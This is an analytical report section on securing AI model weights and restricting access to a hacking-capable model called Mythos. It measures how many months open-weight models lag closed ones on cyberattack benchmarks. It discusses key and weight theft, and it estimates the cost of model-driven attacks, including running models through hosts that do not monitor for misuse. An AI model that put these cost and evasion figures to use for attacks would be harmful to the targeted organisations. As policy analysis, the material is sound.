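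A developer can cancel a stolen access key within minutes of learning about the theft, so nearly all the delay comes from detecting it. Until then, the thief looks like the legitimate customer. A thief using a key for a public model is still subject to its filters. A key stolen from a vetted security company would be more dangerous because the thief would face fewer filters. The number of such keys will grow as developers give vetted access to more organizations.

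Once weights are stolen or published, the developer can't repair or withdraw the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, because a spy agency that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer's defenses can probably stop:

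| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it therefore left out some of the attackers at level 3. The levels describe how hard a theft is and don't predict how long a defense will last. A company at level 3 might keep its weights from criminals for years but lose them to a foreign intelligence service in the first week. If that service kept the copy to itself, the restriction would still delay everyone else.

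### Who is left outside

Withdrawing a model affects everyone who relies on it. The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 without details of the security concern. Anthropic had to cut off a model that it says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom had nothing to do with the bypass. Some American organizations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26, while foreign partners waited longer. A company could also use its power to withdraw a model against a competitor or a critic.

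This power could also make structured access easier to govern. A court or regulator can order a developer to restore a user's access or explain a refusal, but no one can supervise everyone who has downloaded a model. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, and it complained that the June order did not follow one. Until such a process exists, access depends on the judgment of a few companies and officials.

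Access through a developer's servers also limits outside researchers, because a normal account lets them see a model's answers but not change its weights or study its internal activity. The experiments on tamper resistance, for example, all needed models whose weights the researchers could alter. Shevlane thought developers could offer researchers deeper access through the same kind of service. That would help, but the developer would still choose the researchers and could restrict what they publish, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research showed.

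The main drawback for defenders is that many are left out. Anthropic chose Glasswing partners whose software many others depend on, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it also thinks that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 partners in June 2026 were at most one in a thousand of those. Security teams can now apply for vetted access, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may struggle to pass the checks. Filters will block other defenders when they most need help, as happened to Hugging Face when commercial models refused to analyze the attack on it in July.

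Despite these drawbacks, the restricted release gave the first partners time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, or about 180 a day since the launch. Anthropic says the hard part now is checking, reporting and repairing them. If so, giving the model to thousands more organizations in April would have increased the backlog of known flaws more than it sped up repairs. It would also have made theft or misuse more likely. The benefits of the restriction probably outweighed its drawbacks for the first few months.

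That judgment depends on attackers having no equally good model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by September 30, Anthropic was already warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivaled Mythos in hacking.

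## Comparisons of closed and open-weight models: how long restricted access holds a lead

Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users holds back attackers only until another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. This delay, the open-weight lag, is the longest that any one developer's restrictions can work, however good they are, and it depends on the fastest open-weight developer. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from two to ten months.

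### The AI Security Institute's hacking tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published the most detailed measurement of closed models' lead in a dangerous capability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had done about equally well.

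The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Of these, 18 suit a technical person with little security background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight require more than ten years. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February, at all four levels of difficulty, a lag of about four months. V4-Pro, released in April, matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of about five months.

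The second test used simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, and V4-Pro's lag on the networks was longer.

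AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks. It is also unclear whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going. Because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, their true lag may be a little shorter. Earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap has since narrowed by about two or three months.

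The open-weight models were also cheaper. At list prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker could try a task about 45 times with V4-Pro for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. If V4-Pro solved a harder task only 5% of the time, and the attempts were independent, 45 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Comparisons that allow every model the same number of attempts don't account for this price difference, so the lag for an attacker on a fixed budget may be shorter than AISI's figures.

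### Other measurements

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on its general capabilities index. For each day in a period, it takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the open-weight model needs to come out ahead in only 5% of the recalculations to count as level. By this rule, the lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

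Lyptus Research compared the time horizons of closed and open-weight models on hacking, as The Decoder reports, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared time horizons by fitting trends to METR's data. Epoch AI has since built a separate index for hacking, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies to GLM-5.3, Z.ai's model from August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, includes a test in which models have to reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

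The most recent general assessment, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is from December 3. For each major open-weight model, it measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an Artificial Analysis index to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Measurement | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
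| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, hacking time horizons | Models up to early 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, time horizons from METR's data | Report of September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
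| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 4, 2026 | 64 days |

### Why the figures disagree

Even for a single model, the lag depends heavily on the test. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 with a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, which suggests almost no lag. Raschka's index puts the lag at two months. In hacking, AISI found the model level with Claude Mythos 5, which had come out almost five months before Moonshot published the weights. Part of the longer lag in hacking may be deliberate, since Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data.

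Developers can train their models for public tests, and the companies behind open-weight models seem to do this more. In 2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, where faulty setups can make a model perform slightly worse. Still, the seven-month lag on the furniture test, which few developers can have trained for, also suggests that public tests understate how far open-weight models trail. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar experience in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3 scored above Anthropic's Fable 5 on their selection of benchmarks,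 but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

A gap in ability also doesn't translate into a fixed amount of time. If the time horizons of closed models double every d months, and the best closed model's horizon is R times that of the best open-weight model, the lag is

L = d × log2(R)

Mozilla's figures, a doubling time of 5.5 months and a ratio of 1.74, give a lag of 4.4 months. If closed models started doubling their horizons every three months, the same ratio would mean a lag of 2.4 months. The lag can therefore shrink without open-weight models getting any closer in ability. On Epoch AI's general index, the average gap in score in early 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, about twice the four-month lag that Epoch AI reports. The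 generous rule for catching up explains some of this difference. The rest probably comes from the uneven progress of the best closed models, whose scores can stay flat for a few months and then jump.

The measured lag also depends on the end date used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind on December 3, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The 6-to-7-month lag reported for GLM-5.3 seems to include some days added after launch, because Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from October. When Z.ai launched the model in mid-August, the lag would have been closer to 4 or 5 months.

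Finally, all these measurements start when a closed model becomes public, which may be months after it was trained. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public got Fable 5. According to Raschka, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo reached Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5's release. Counted from the assumed end of Mythos's training, the lag would be 289 days.

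### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos

In July, open-weight models were still well short of Mythos Preview. AISI and CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, assessed Kimi K3 together. It reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In May, AISI had tested a version of Mythos Preview that completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026).

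GLM-5.3 came closer in August, at least on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in source code. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's own results as 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores this close suggest that the test is nearly saturated, a problem Epoch AI had already described with early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 was clearly behind on harder tests of turning flaws into working attacks. According to a summary on the personal site news.baeke.info (2026), it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 105 tasks on ExploitGym, against 181. Anthropic's September warning that GLM-5.3 rivaled Mythos was therefore fair for finding flaws but premature for exploiting them.

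The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro has very probably matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, based on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI did not compare Kimi with Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview and is presumably no worse at hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 211 days later, on November 4, or just under seven months. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use such an interval to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

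Attackers can do damage with models less capable than Mythos. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into attacks that work with one click. It did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already argued in June that open-weight progress left little point in debating access to Mythos. That was premature for full attacks on a network, since the best open-weight model at the time stalled about a third of the way through, but it was closer to the truth for narrower attacks like those on Firefox.

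### Why an average doesn't predict the next case

Raschka gives the lag at release for five prominent open-weight models: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. The average is 107 days, but the longest lag is almost three times the shortest. A defender relying on the average would have been six weeks late for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Cloutier and colleagues explain the variation as a cycle in which a closed developer discovers a new way to train models and takes the lead, then the others work out the method and catch up. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, kept its lead for 8.5 months, until DeepSeek updated R1. Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current period of AI agents, kept its lead for 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each new period. However, this conclusion is based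 on only three periods, and GPT-5.2, released within weeks of Opus 4.5, kept its lead for six months.

Extrapolating a recent trend is also unreliable. In June 2026, Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, projected from the shrinking gap on one popular index that it would reach zero on December 3. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, though on a different index. Dborin's own average over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months, so the apparent trend came largely from the choice of index.

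The lag can also change abruptly. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from later training. Two months of that training more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting flaws. AISI warned in July that its figure of 4 to 7 months for the lag did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, although in December it found that the gap had broadly held.

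### From published weights to a home computer

A published model can still be too large for most people to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. At one byte per weight, holding them in memory would take 2.8 terabytes, which would need 88 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.

Models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that they matched the best models within a year. If the same holds for hacking, a model as good as Mythos Preview would run on a home computer by about April 2027, five months after Kimi's weights came out. This estimate is uncertain because the finding is more than a year old and Epoch AI did not base it on hacking tests.

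This extra delay mainly affects people who need to work in private. Anyone else can rent chips or pay a company that hosts the model. AISI's prices suggest that a long attempt to attack a network costs tens of dollars at most with the models it tested. An attacker who finds a host that doesn't monitor for misuse can use the model without restrictions.

### Separating natural lag from delay caused by policy

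Much of the open-weight lag would exist without any safety restrictions. Closed developers keep their weights private because they sell access to their models, and their rivals need time to work out new methods, often with fewer chips. Opus 4.6, for example, was on general sale from its first day, and GLM-5.2 still took four months to match it.

Restrictions could lengthen the lag by slowing rivals. For the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, outsiders could not openly train on the answers of a Mythos-class model. Keeping the model off the market therefore delayed rivals directly by at most 63 days. The delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, which gave rivals another strong model to learn from.

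Filters on a closed model's answers may also slow rivals that train on those answers. Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. A model trained on filtered answers could learn a lot about programming but see few examples of attacks. This is a hypothesis, and hacking may instead be harder to copy than other skills.

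The clearest example of a delay caused by policy came from an open-weight developer. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The policy may not account for the full two weeks, since a wait of this length may be fairly normal. Moonshot published the weights of K3 11 days after launch and those of K3.1 Pro after 12 days.

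To isolate the effect of a restriction, one would ideally compare two equally capable closed models, one restricted and one not, and see how long open-weight developers took to match each. The closest practical substitute is to compare a restricted ability with an unrestricted one, before and after the restriction began. If H is the lag in hacking and G the lag in general ability, the extra delay is

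(H_after − G_after) − (H_before − G_before)

Subtracting G removes the effect of anything that slows open-weight developers in every field, such as a shortage of chips or money. Subtracting the earlier difference then removes any extra lag that hacking already had.

The published figures allow a very rough estimate of how much the Mythos restriction added to open-weight models' lag in hacking. Before the restriction could have had much effect, GLM-5.2 lagged by 4 to 7 months in hacking, and open-weight models lagged by about four months in general ability, a difference of zero to three months. Kimi K3.1 Pro later lagged by about five months in hacking and two in general ability, a difference of three months. The restriction would then have added between zero and three months. However, the two general-ability figures come from different indexes with different rules, and the hacking figures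 before and after the restriction each come from a single model. Moonshot's removal of hacking material also raises the estimate, while OpenAI's hacking safeguards, which took effect in February, before the Mythos restriction, may lower it.

A proper comparison would run every major model through the same private tests of hacking and ordinary programming, and would cover several restricted and unrestricted releases. AISI already runs the hacking tests. The comparison would also require the date each closed model finished training, which developers rarely disclose.
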